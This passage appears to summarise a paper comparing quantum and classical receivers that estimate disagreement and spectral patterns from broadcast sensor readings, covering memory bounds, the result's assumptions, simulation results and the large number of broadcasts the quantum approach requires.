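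The quantum receiver needs O(log N) logical qubits and a similar number of classical bits, while every classical receiver needs Ω(√N) bits in the worst case. The gap remains even when the broadcasts come in random order, because they all come before the map. If the map came first, a classical receiver could pick a few pairs of neighbours and store only their readings.

The result also assumes that nobody keeps a copy of the readings, that the timing and order of the broadcasts reveal nothing about the sensors' positions, and that the logical qubits are free of errors. Whoever supplies the map must sort the pairs of neighbours into groups without overlaps, and neither receiver's memory total includes the memory needed for this sorting.

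Gülbahar could simulate the circuits gate by gate for up to 524,288 sensors because each copy takes at most 24 qubits and can run separately. The simulated receiver had to decide whether disagreement was low or high, on grids where it was clearly one or the other. With 512 copies, its decision differed from that of an exact classical calculation in fewer than 1% of trials at every size up to 65,536 sensors.

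In a separate comparison on the hardest known cases with 16,384 sensors, an ideal quantum receiver needed about 2,600 qubits, while a classical method that stores a random sample of sensors needed about 41,000 bits. Storing every reading would take 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. But the quantum receiver needs far more broadcasts. Under the best proven bound, preparing 112 copies with a total error of 0.005 requires each reading to arrive about 330,000 times.

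The paper's second task, spectral estimation, separates patterns that vary slowly across the network from those that change between neighbours. It requires information about all pairs within several steps of each other, so it needs many more copies. For a simulated network of 1,024 sensors, the proven bound ranges from 420,000 to 6.6 million copies, depending on the resolution, although all the readings would fit in 4,096 bits.
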